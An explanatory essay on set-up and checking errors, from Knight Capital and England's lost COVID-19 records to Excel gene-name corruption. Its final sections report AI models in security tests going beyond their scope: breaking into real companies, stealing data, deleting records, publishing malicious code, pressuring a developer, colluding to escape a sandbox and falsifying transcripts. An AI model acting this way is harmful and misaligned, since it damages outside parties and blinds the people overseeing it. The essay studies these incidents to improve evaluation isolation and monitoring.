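When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent small orders continuously. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own.

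Soon after the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in one account. The account had a $2 million limit, but the software that sent the orders was not connected to it. The monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy, and it did not raise alarms or display limits, so whoever was watching had to remember the limits. Knight also lacked written guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to repair SMARS while it was still trading, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where the code was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

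The technician's omission was necessary for the disaster but far from sufficient. If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, retested it in 2005 or chosen a new flag in 2012, missing a server would probably have caused only minor trouble. Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without biological filters for a similar reason, because a flag there had a second effect where nobody intended one.

According to the SEC, a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the loss. That is believable, because confirming that eight servers hold the same code is much easier than finding a flaw in someone's reasoning. The 60% detection rate for spreadsheet errors probably understates how often such a check would work. The SEC also faulted Knight for having no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. This kind of check, called reconciliation, compares two records of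 the same thing. It could have caught the problem without anyone guessing which step had gone wrong, because 212 orders went in and millions came out.

Knight could have learned this from an incident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send bad orders. The SEC criticised it for preventing only "the exact problem at hand from recurring". JPMorgan's staff had made much the same mistake with the error of 10 April, and Redwood Research made a similar criticism of Anthropic over the repeated exposure of the chain of thought in training.

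Knight's chief executive had to certify each year that the firm's controls complied with the SEC's rule. In 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply, without noticing the error. Eight senior employees had already signed a report with a similar error. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings, in the first action that the SEC (2013) had brought under the rule.

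### Two later errors

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, as the Financial Times reported the following February. An employee was entering the payment by hand on a rarely used backup screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances about 90 minutes after the payment went through. Citigroup reversed the payment several hours later, and no money left the bank.

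The sum was more than 30 times Citigroup's total assets, so a simple upper limit on the amount field would have blocked it. The check that caught the error compared balances and did not depend on anyone rereading the entry.

A mistake that looks like a valid entry is harder to stop. In February 2023, an employee of Norway's sovereign wealth fund typed 1 December instead of 1 November in an Excel file. According to *Breaking out of the cells*, this led the fund to miscalculate the make-up of its benchmark index, which cost it 980 million kroner ($92 million). Both dates are valid, so limiting what the field accepts would not have helped, and catching the error required a person or system that knew the right date.

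### Why disasters are a poor guide to frequency

All these cases became public because something large or embarrassing happened. As Kugel puts it, people see the consequences of spreadsheet errors only when a disaster becomes public. Such cases can show how an error causes harm, but not how often errors occur or what share of them do harm.

It can also make a common practice look dangerous merely because it is common. Suppose people run 900 risk models by hand and software runs another 100, and 1% of each kind fail disastrously. Nine of the ten disasters will involve manual work, even though the manual models are no riskier than the automated ones. Comparing the two kinds requires data on the 990 models that did not fail, which failure reports don't cover.

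The direction of an error affects whether anyone hears of it. If JPMorgan's spreadsheet had doubled the volatility instead of halving it, the traders would have had to hold smaller positions. The bank might have missed some profit or avoided most of the loss, and no task force would have checked the formulas. Even the formula that halved the volatility might have stayed in use for years if the trade had made money.

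Near misses would give a better idea of how often these errors happen, but firms rarely publish them. The Financial Times obtained an internal Citigroup count showing 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024. Hardly any had become public.

The same bias affects claims about remedies. The SEC concluded that a second checker could have prevented the loss at a firm that had none. But it does not issue orders against firms that had no second checker and lost nothing, or against firms whose second checker caught the mistake. A second checker can also miss an error, as Citigroup's did when approving the $81 trillion.

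## Public health and research: lost records and altered data

JPMorgan and Knight Capital were losing money, so they could not overlook their errors for long. A health agency that drops a record, or an economist who averages the wrong rows, may have no such loss to alert them, and the error can last until somebody compares the result with another source. It took about a week to find the error for a batch of COVID-19 cases in England, and three years for an influential paper on public debt. Biologists have known since 2004 that Excel turns some gene names into dates, but corrupted names were still appearing in new papers 18 years later.

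### How England lost track of 15,841 cases

In the autumn of 2020, England used contact tracing to try to slow the spread of COVID-19. Staff at NHS Test and Trace, a national service, asked people who had tested positive whom they had recently met, and told those contacts to isolate themselves for 14 days. Contacts had to be reached quickly because they could infect others before learning they had been exposed.

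Public Health England (PHE) collected positive test results from laboratories. Its automated process used Excel files to move results from community testing sites into its central systems. From there, cases went into the published daily total and to the contact tracers. Patients received their own results by a separate route, which kept working.

*Does Contact Tracing Work?* (Fetzer and Graeber, 2020) reports that the process used XLS, an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows per sheet. If a batch of results needs 70,000 rows, the last 4,464 are lost. The shortened file still opens and every row left in it is correct, so the next program loads it as usual. Such a process can start failing without anyone changing it, once the test results need more rows than the file can hold.

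Baroness Harding, the head of NHS Test and Trace, gave a slightly different official explanation in a letter of 12 October, which the UK Parliament published. She wrote that the old format was not the cause and that some Excel files had exceeded a size threshold "and so were not uploaded". This suggests that whole files went missing, not just their last rows. Either way, the gap went unnoticed for about a week, although Harding wrote that the service already had automated and manual checks. Comparing the records sent with those received would have exposed it under both accounts.

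The human part of this failure was the decision to rely on files with a fixed capacity while testing was expanding, apparently without counting the rows that came out. Nobody deleted a row by hand, so it was not a slip like a mistyped date.

The daily totals in the week before the discovery looked believable. Fetzer and Graeber report an average of 4,853 and a range of 3,277 to 5,599. Once PHE added the missing cases, the total jumped to 10,436 on 3 October and 21,140 on 4 October.

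Public Health England (PHE) found the problem overnight on Friday 2 October. Its *PHE statement on delayed reporting of COVID-19 cases* (2020) put the number of cases missing from the daily figures at 15,841, all from between 25 September and 2 October. These made up 15% to 20% of new cases in that period, and tracers expected them to lead to about 48,000 recent contacts. By Harding's account, the tracers had all the records by 1 a.m. on 3 October. About 75% of the cases had been due only since 30 September, so most were a few days late. Test and Trace added 6,000 hours of tracing work and had reached 79% of the people concerned by 12 October. PHE began splitting large files into smaller ones while it waited for a replacement system it had already ordered.

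### How much harm the delay did

Fetzer and Graeber argued that the error had accidentally created something close to an experiment that researchers could hardly run on purpose, in which some towns are denied contact tracing at random. This was because the error affected some areas much more than others for reasons unrelated to the state of their outbreaks.

PHE had published only a national total, so the researchers estimated how many cases each area had lost by comparing old and new versions of the public case data. For tests taken between 20 and 27 September, they subtracted the number of positive cases known on 2 October from the final number known in November. Laboratories and PHE would normally have reported nearly all of those cases by 2 October, so the difference is a fair estimate of the late referrals. The total was 7,242 cases across 315 districts. This is less than half of the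 official total because it leaves out later tests, for which the error was harder to distinguish from the usual reporting delay.

They then used a method called difference-in-differences. In an invented example, two districts both have 10 new cases a day per 100,000 people before the error. Afterwards, the district with few late referrals rises to 20 and the district with many rises to 25. The method assumes that without the error both would have risen by the same amount, so it attributes the extra 5 cases to the late referrals. In simplified form, the calculation for all the districts was:

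cases per person = district effect + date effect + *β* × late referrals per person + controls

The district effect accounts for lasting differences between places, and the date effect accounts for nationwide changes from day to day. The late-referral term applies only after the error began, and *β* is the number of extra daily cases associated with each late referral. The controls allow case trends after the error to vary with districts' earlier levels of infection and testing. In a stricter version, Fetzer and Graeber paired each district with a similar one. Adur and Watford, for example, had closely matching outbreaks, but Adur had 6.3 late referrals per 100,000 people and Watford had 3.44.

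The estimate of *β* was about 0.6, which over six weeks amounts to 25 extra cases for each late referral. Multiplied by 7,242, that gives about 184,000 infections. Across their different methods, Fetzer and Graeber estimated between 126,836 and 185,188 extra infections, or 22.5% to 32.8% of all cases in the period, and between 1,521 and 2,049 extra deaths. Their main method, however, gives 2,433 deaths, which is outside that range. They advised readers not to take the sizes of the estimates at face value. The abstract of the journal version, *Measuring the scientific effectiveness of contact tracing* (2021), instead reports that proper tracing led to 63% fewer later infections and 66% fewer deaths than delayed tracing.

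The estimates depend mainly on the assumption that districts with more late referrals were not already heading for a worse outbreak that autumn. Several tests support this. Late referrals had no clear relationship with case numbers before the error, and cases that were slow to appear on other dates did not predict later growth. But a district at the start of a surge would have had more tests in late September, and so more records to lose, and the controls may not have removed all of that effect. The method also treats districts as separate, although infections cross their borders. People may also have taken fewer precautions because the published local figures were too low, but adding data on people's movements did not change the results.

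Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event*, studied the affected people instead of districts. They obtained the list of missing records, 15,861 by their count, and compared 15,285 of these cases with 43,742 others from community testing at about the same time. Tracing typically finished six days after the test for the cases with missing records and three days after it for the others. Tracers reached 51% of the contacts in the first group and 58% in the second.

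The delay should have done the most harm to the people whom patients' contacts went on to meet. A patient has usually infected others before the test result arrives, but a contact who isn't told about the exposure keeps meeting people. Of those who lived outside the contact's household, 7.9% caught the virus in the delayed group and 5.9% in the other. Most of the people recorded lived in the contact's household, however, and the overall rates were almost identical, at 5.8% and 5.7%. Hospital admissions barely differed either (3.4% and 3.2%), and there were too few deaths to compare. Findlater and colleagues concluded that the delay had a limited effect on health.

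Fetzer and Graeber's range works out to 8 to 12 extra infections for each of the 15,841 missing cases. In the data of Findlater and colleagues, the delayed cases had about 2,700 contacts who became cases themselves, fewer than one for every five delayed cases. To produce Fetzer and Graeber's range, a delay of about three days would have had to start a remarkable number of chains of infection, even though such chains can grow a great deal in six weeks.

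But Findlater and colleagues probably underestimate the harm. They could count only contacts that patients had named. Their comparison group may also have suffered from the error, because the backlog slowed tracing for everyone. Fetzer and Graeber show that the share of contacts reached within 24 hours fell from over 80% to just above 60%, and took about a month to recover. Several of Findlater's team worked for the UK Health Security Agency, so they were assessing a mistake by their employer's predecessor, PHE. The delay very likely caused some extra infections, but the widely reported figure of 125,000 is more likely too high than too low.

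### How Excel turns genes into dates

The missing COVID-19 records still existed in another system, so PHE could restore them within hours. Information is harder to recover when software overwrites it.

Excel automatically classifies each spreadsheet entry as text, a number or a date, and it can misclassify gene symbols. For example, it treats *SEPT2*, the symbol for the gene septin 2, as 2 September. Excel stores dates as a count of days from the start of 1900, so if someone opened a list containing *SEPT2* in 2016, the cell would hold the number 42615 and display "2-Sep". Changing the cell's format back to text produces "42615", not *SEPT2*. Excel also reads laboratory codes that contain an E between digits, such as 2310009E13, as numbers in scientific notation.

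Researchers reported in *BMC Bioinformatics* in 2004 that Excel can convert gene names into dates or numbers. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature* (2016), Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta measured how common the problem still was. They wrote a program to search the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015, then opened every suspicious file to confirm the error. Of 3,597 papers with Excel gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained at least one converted name. The rate in *BMC Bioinformatics* was 13.8%.

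The errors altered 23,861 gene names, only about 34 per affected paper, in lists that can contain thousands of genes. The original papers' conclusions may well be hardly ever affected, as some researchers argue, but other scientists reuse these lists, and anyone who searches them for *SEPT2* will miss the converted entries. Another column, such as an identification number, usually shows which gene it was, but 166 of the 987 affected files had no such column. Without one, the date may not identify the gene, because *MARC1* and *MARCH1* are different genes and both can turn into 1 March.

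The 2016 survey attracted wide attention, and Ziemann and three others expected the error rate to fall. *Gene name errors* (Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues, 2021) reports that 3,436 of 11,117 papers with Excel gene lists from 2014 to 2020 (30.9%) had errors. The rate stayed between 28% and 33% each year, and was 29.8% in 2016 and 31.4% in 2020. The affected papers made up about 2% of all 166,139 genomics papers in the search.

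The rise from 19.6% to 30.9% doesn't show that scientists had become more careless, because the newer survey covered many more journals and its program also recognised five-digit numbers such as 42615, which the older program had missed. Files with such numbers made up about 16% of the affected files in a subset the team examined. Removing that share would lower the rate only to about 26%, so the wider choice of papers probably explains much of the remaining difference. The steady rate within the newer survey is better evidence of the trend, because the same program checked every year.

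Scientists publishing in prestigious journals did no better. Errors appeared in 53% of *Cell* papers with gene lists and 44% of such papers in *Nature*. Abeysooriya and colleagues suspect that papers in these journals have more and longer lists, but they didn't test this.

A workaround can also stop working. In 2016, Google Sheets left gene names unchanged, while LibreOffice, a free alternative to Excel, converted them. By 2021, Google Sheets converted them and LibreOffice did not. A laboratory that had switched to Google Sheets on the earlier advice would have had the problem again through no fault of its own. Which names are converted also depends on the language setting. *MEI1* can become a date in May, apparently because *mei* is Dutch for May.

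Publicity could help only scientists who heard about the problem and remembered it each time they opened a file. The committee that names human genes eventually replaced 27 symbols that Excel was converting, according to *The importance of being the HGNC*. *MARCH1*, for example, became *MARCHF1*. The new symbols protect anyone who uses them, including people who have never heard of the problem. But Excel could still convert gene names from other species. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded the gene names of plants, animals, fungi and other organisms into Excel, 1,544 names from 104 groups of organisms turned into dates.

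*Gene Updater*, a paper about a tool for repairing gene names, reports a small sample from after the renaming. Of 81 files with gene symbols that a group of journals published in June 2022, 28 (35%) contained date errors. The sample counts files instead of papers, so it can't show whether the error rate had changed, but it does show that the errors continued.

Microsoft widely released a setting that turns off the conversion on 19 October 2023, according to MyBroadband's *Microsoft adds Excel setting to fix scientific data mess-up* (2023). That was 19 years after the first warning. Excel still converts data by default, according to Microsoft's *Set automatic data conversions*, and users have to find the setting and choose which conversions to disable, which someone who doesn't know about the error has no reason to do.

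### The rows missing from Reinhart and Rogoff

In 2010, the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published "Growth in a Time of Debt", a paper on whether countries with large public debts grow more slowly. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 rich countries by each country's debt relative to its annual output. Average growth was 2.8% a year where debt was between 60% and 90% of output, and −0.1% where it was above 90%. Politicians who wanted to cut government spending often cited the paper, and the 2013 budget plan of US Representative Paul Ryan used it as its only evidence on how debt affects growth.

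Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried and failed to reproduce the result. Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data but not the exact series, years and methods they had used. The World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) quotes Robert Pollin, one of Herndon's professors, who at first assumed the student must be wrong. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent the working spreadsheet on request. Herndon, Pollin and Michael Ash posted their critique less than two weeks later.

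The formula for the postwar average covered rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49. The countries were in alphabetical order, apparently from the bottom up, so the formula left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* (Herndon, Ash and Pollin, 2013), the journal version of the critique, separates this error from two disputed choices. Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the first postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and had given each country equal weight regardless of how many years it had spent above 90%.

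The critique recalculates average growth above the 90% line with each combination of these factors:

| Factors included | Average growth above 90% |
|---|---|
| None: all data, with every year weighted equally | 2.2% |
| Missing rows only | 1.9% |
| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight per country only | 1.9% |
| Missing rows and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Missing rows and equal country weights | 1.4% |
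| Excluded years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error | −0.1% |

The missing rows lowered the result by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points, depending on which other factors were already present. The excluded years and country weights together lowered it by 1.9 points without any spreadsheet error.

Those two choices had such a large combined effect because of New Zealand. Its debt was above 90% of output in five postwar years, when its growth was 7.7%, 11.9%, −9.9%, 10.8% and −7.6%, an average of 2.6%. Excluding the first four years left only 1951, when growth was −7.6%. Weighting countries equally then made that one year count as much as Britain's 19 years above 90%, when growth averaged 2.4%.

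The wrong formula left out five countries, but only Belgium's omission changed this average. Austria and Denmark never had debts above 90% in the period, and the high-debt years of Australia and Canada had already been excluded. The remaining seven countries had average growth of 2.9% (Greece), 2.4% (Ireland), 1.0% (Italy), 0.7% (Japan), −7.6% (New Zealand), 2.4% (Britain) and −2.0% (the United States). These add up to −0.2, which divided by seven is about 0.0%. Adding Belgium's 2.6% brings the total to 2.4 and the average across eight countries to 0.3%.

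The last line of the table comes from a copying error. New Zealand's −7.6% became −7.9% when it was copied from one sheet to another. This lowered the average by only about 0.04 points, but it changed the published figure from 0.0% to −0.1%, which suggested decline instead of stagnation.

### What the economists conceded

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the formula error at once. In a statement on the website of the Institute for New Economic Thinking, they called it "sobering" but did not think it affected their central message. In *Responding to Our Critics* (2013), they denied selecting data to suit their conclusion and pointed out that they had also left out Spain's fast growth in the 1960s, when its debt was low, although including it would have strengthened their case.

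Both sides have a reasonable argument about how to weight countries, and checking formulas could not settle the dispute. Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, defends equal country weights as a normal way to stop one country's peculiarities from dominating an average. Successive years in one country also resemble each other, so 19 British years do not carry 19 times as much information as one. Herndon and colleagues concede that this could justify some adjustment, but argue that it does not justify giving one New Zealand year the same weight as all 19 British years.

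The excluded years are harder to classify. Herndon and colleagues call the exclusions deliberate, but Reinhart and Rogoff (2013), in *Errata*, describe restoring New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949 as a "coding correction", because their own summary table listed those years as part of the sample. On that account, some of the exclusions were accidental. An audit trail would have shown whether they were.

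Their corrections also show how much the average depended on the data. Restoring the missing countries raised average growth at debt levels above 90% of GDP by about 0.3 percentage points. The average was then either 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two published histories of New Zealand's economy was used.

Reinhart and Rogoff said that they had always relied on the median, the middle value, which extreme years affect less. In the original paper, median growth fell from 2.9% to 1.6% when debt passed 90% of output. They cited those medians in their defence on 25 April, but ten days later the *Errata* showed that the same wrong range had affected the medians too. After the corrections, the fall was 0.4 points with one New Zealand series and 1.0 with the other. They also checked every cell in the spreadsheet and found a few blanks that should have contained numbers. Filling them in changed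 some results by another 0.1 or 0.2 points.

The −0.1% figure came mostly from decisions about data and weights, although the World Economic Forum's guide attributes it to a basic Excel error. Correcting the formula alone would have raised average growth in the above-90% debt group only to 0.3%, still far below the 2.8% in the group beneath it.

### Why some errors surfaced sooner

| Case | What went missing or changed | What could have revealed it | Who found it |
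|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 15,841 records, which reached tracers late | Fewer records arriving than laboratories had sent | PHE, after about a week |
| Gene names | The names of certain genes, sometimes beyond recovery | Dates or numbers in a column of names | Outside researchers, often years after publication |
| Debt and growth | Five of 20 countries in the averages | A formula covering 15 rows instead of 20 | A graduate student, after three years |

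A careful reader can find a converted gene name because the wrong entry is still there. Sorting the column is enough to reveal it, since Excel puts numbers and dates at the top. Ziemann and colleagues found several files with errors in the first few lines, which suggests that nobody had looked at them closely before publication. Missing rows are much harder to find by reading. If a list of COVID-19 cases has been cut short, the remaining entries are all correct, so a reviewer has to know how many cases to expect to notice that some are missing.

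PHE also had the advantage that new data kept arriving, so reporting delays could be detected. Normally, about 95% of positive cases appeared in the published figures within five days of the test. According to Fetzer and Graeber, this share fell to roughly 60% during the error. Anyone tracking it could have raised the alarm, even though the daily totals looked plausible. A published paper has no such stream of new data, so an error in it can remain until someone tries to repeat the work.

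Herndon knew that the published numbers didn't match the public data, but he couldn't tell why until he received the working spreadsheet. Outsiders who read an AI developer's system card are usually in the same position he was in before then, because they can see the published results but not the working files.

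## Errors in setting up and scoring AI safety evaluations

The best-documented set-up error in AI safety work was an internet connection left open during tests that Anthropic believed were simulations. As a result, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations in 2026.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises. The tester hides secret information (the flag) on a machine in a made-up network and tells the model to break in and retrieve it. The results help a developer judge how dangerous the model would be in an attacker's hands. Developers usually run these tests without the safeguards that block hacking in released models, to see what the underlying model can do. That is safe only if the model can't reach real systems. Anthropic runs some of these exercises itself and pays outside firms to build others. The security company Irregular built the ones that went wrong.

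### Six runs among 141,006

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company discovered the incidents. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had still not managed to reach one of the three organisations. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

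The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have accessed the internet. The three incidents occurred in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, so a person reading 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding one of the six.

The search also missed an incident because Anthropic had wrongly left out a set of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering records for outside investigators. They included a fourth intrusion, from January 2026, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A filter picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

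| Model | Runs | What else was wrong with the test | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | The target went offline, and the model could not abort the task | Broke into outsiders' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | The fictional target shared its name with a real company | Copied credentials and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | One possible solution led through a public software registry | Published malicious software, which ran on 15 outside systems |
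| Internal research model | 1 | The model could not reach the intended target | Scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's systems |

In every case, the prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access but didn't list the systems the model was allowed to attack. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone watching would have had plenty of time to stop it.

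### Who should have closed the connection

Anthropic wrote the statement that there was no internet access, but the machines Irregular ran did have access. In July, Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the mismatch until Anthropic's search.

Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later gave a slightly different explanation. According to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026), Lahav told Bloomberg that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests, mentioned time pressure, and said that Irregular had fixed the problem that day. A misunderstanding would mean that each company assumed something different about the set-up, while unconfigured controls sound more like an omitted step. Both may be true, and Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose because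 real attackers have it. A written specification would help with the first problem and a checklist with the second. In either case, someone could have found the open connection by trying to load a web page from inside the test.

Nobody made that check, or made it well enough to find the problem. Anthropic says it could also have helped to validate every route to the internet before the tests began, watch the logs in real time, and review transcripts and network logs more thoroughly. In August Anthropic added that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally it only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards, using software. A company-wide security drive that spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

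Irregular made a second manual error in the Opus 4.7 case. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real company. This time they missed a little-known website. The mistake would have been harmless if the connection had been closed, just as Knight Capital's leftover code did no harm until a technician missed a server.

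Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations for a new model. People working at that speed are likely to skip checks, although the company doesn't blame the deadline for the missed name.

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, points out that Irregular gives three incompatible reasons for the name clash: a human oversight, the obscurity of the website, and the possibility that new websites appear after a test has been designed. Woodward adds that Irregular's plan to recheck names before each run would directly address only the last. That seems a little strict, since a second search might catch what the first one missed, but an identical search would probably miss it again.

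Irregular also traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Outsiders can't resolve the discrepancy because Irregular has not published a count of incidents. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the company declined to say whether other clients were affected.

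At least three other developers were affected. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that a misconfigured Irregular test had let an OpenAI model exploit a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. Meta found that an unreleased model had changed a website's database during an Irregular test in early July. EconoTimes also cites a Wall Street Journal report, confirmed by Google, that a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies during a test in May.

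So one firm's error affected four competing companies, each of which might have regarded Irregular's test as an independent check on its own work. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate failures by models. That is a fair description of how the models got online, but it doesn't explain what they did there.

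### How far it was an operational failure

Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents twice in six weeks. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a test). The models had been told that nothing was real, and Anthropic thought they had arguably been reasonable to believe it. On 31 August it wrote that operational problems were only part of the explanation, and that the models had also shown motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. On 9 September it withdrew the July assessment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

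The change is based mainly on experiments with the Mythos 5 transcript. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be real, whereas the model had clearly described only about 1% that way during the incident. The model could evidently recognise the signs, but the preceding hours of work had biased how it interpreted them.

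The researchers also replayed the moment just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original plan only when a line of output stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

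One of Anthropic's reassurances in July was that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped by itself once it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the model backed off in only about 5% of the replays, so the original outcome was lucky.

The set-up seems more to blame for what Opus 4.7 did. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the name matched and the network led there. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clearer instructions might have prevented most of the harm in that case, though a careful model would have asked before going ahead.

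Anthropic compared models under the same faulty set-up by building a simulated version of an exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rates mean little, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models were correct when they concluded that the environment was fake. But the gap between models suggests that a misconfiguration does far more damage with some models than with others.

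A similar incident happened without any set-up error. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran 122 tests of seven models, deliberately giving them internet access to match what a human attacker could do. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. The two organisations disagree about whether newer models behaved better in later tests because of improved training or because they more often realise they are being tested. If the second explanation is right, the improvement could disappear outside a test.

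Blame is probably best divided between the open connection, which made the intrusions possible, and the models' recklessness, which made them serious. Anthropic believes that none of the four intrusions would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Unlike Knight Capital's old code, a reckless model can't be deleted from the test, because the test is meant to measure its behaviour.

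Anthropic has an interest in how the incidents are explained, because a configuration error is easy to fix and partly somebody else's fault, whereas a misaligned model is the company's own product. It deserves some credit for moving to the less comfortable explanation. It has also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.

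### When the environment is sealed

OpenAI's incident of July 2026 had a different cause. Its models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Checking the settings beforehand would not have exposed the vulnerability, because every setting could have been as intended.

METR investigated this incident on OpenAI's premises for six days, without payment, and published its findings on 26 August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* summarises them. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 took part in the attack, apparently to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

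METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined had been falsified, which may matter more than the escape to anyone scoring an evaluation. People who check scores by reading transcripts assume that the transcripts are accurate. A log that the model can't access would give them something to check the transcripts against.

Calling both kinds of incident "escapes" is misleading because they need different remedies. Testing a connection takes a few minutes and would have been enough to prevent the Irregular cases. Stopping a model that can find unknown vulnerabilities requires stronger isolation, as well as monitoring for attempts to get out.

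### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic also follows these practices internally, and has resumed external testing on that basis.

The first priority is to isolate the test. By default, it should run in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and someone should verify this configuration before every evaluation. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner must determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes out of scope.

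Before a series of runs, the partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own enclosure, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape. People should supervise this closely, ideally with a second enclosure around the first. The partner should then confirm that each challenge can be solved. This seems especially important because in three of the four incidents, the model had trouble reaching its proper target before it turned to someone else's systems. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abort when its target disappeared, and seven more times after that. Anthropic's list doesn't include giving the model a way to stop, although that would have been an obvious remedy in this case.

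Prompts should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody has left a connection open, the description is false and misleads the model, but the instruction still applies.

Anthropic's later experiments suggest that instructions lose their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its permitted scope immediately before a harmful step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and the step. The original session had almost 1,900 actions, so a sentence at the top of the prompt can't have given much protection by the end.

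The last practice is continuous **monitoring** of the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, with the ability to end the run and alert a person. During the incident, one of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the situation as not real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, but it built them afterwards, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new incident would be.

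The practices seem well matched to the known failures, but partners may not follow them under a 48-hour deadline, and Anthropic has not described how it will check. Anthropic also found misconfigurations in its own internal test environments. Models had used some of them, but had not compromised any outside system.

### A head start in the British test

A set-up error can also distort the result of a test in which nothing escapes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported on 1 December 2026 that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network without human help. The institute had not deliberately planted a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

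Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three caveats to that result. The institute chose to measure what the models could do with their safeguards switched off and no security team defending the network. A set-up error also gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access, which gave it a head start.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. If every run started with the same unintended access, these results are strong evidence that the model can succeed on the network as it was set up, but they don't establish that it could succeed on the network as designed. Even 1,000 successes wouldn't establish that, because repeating a test only averages out errors that vary from run to run. The surest remedy is to close the unintended access and run the test again.

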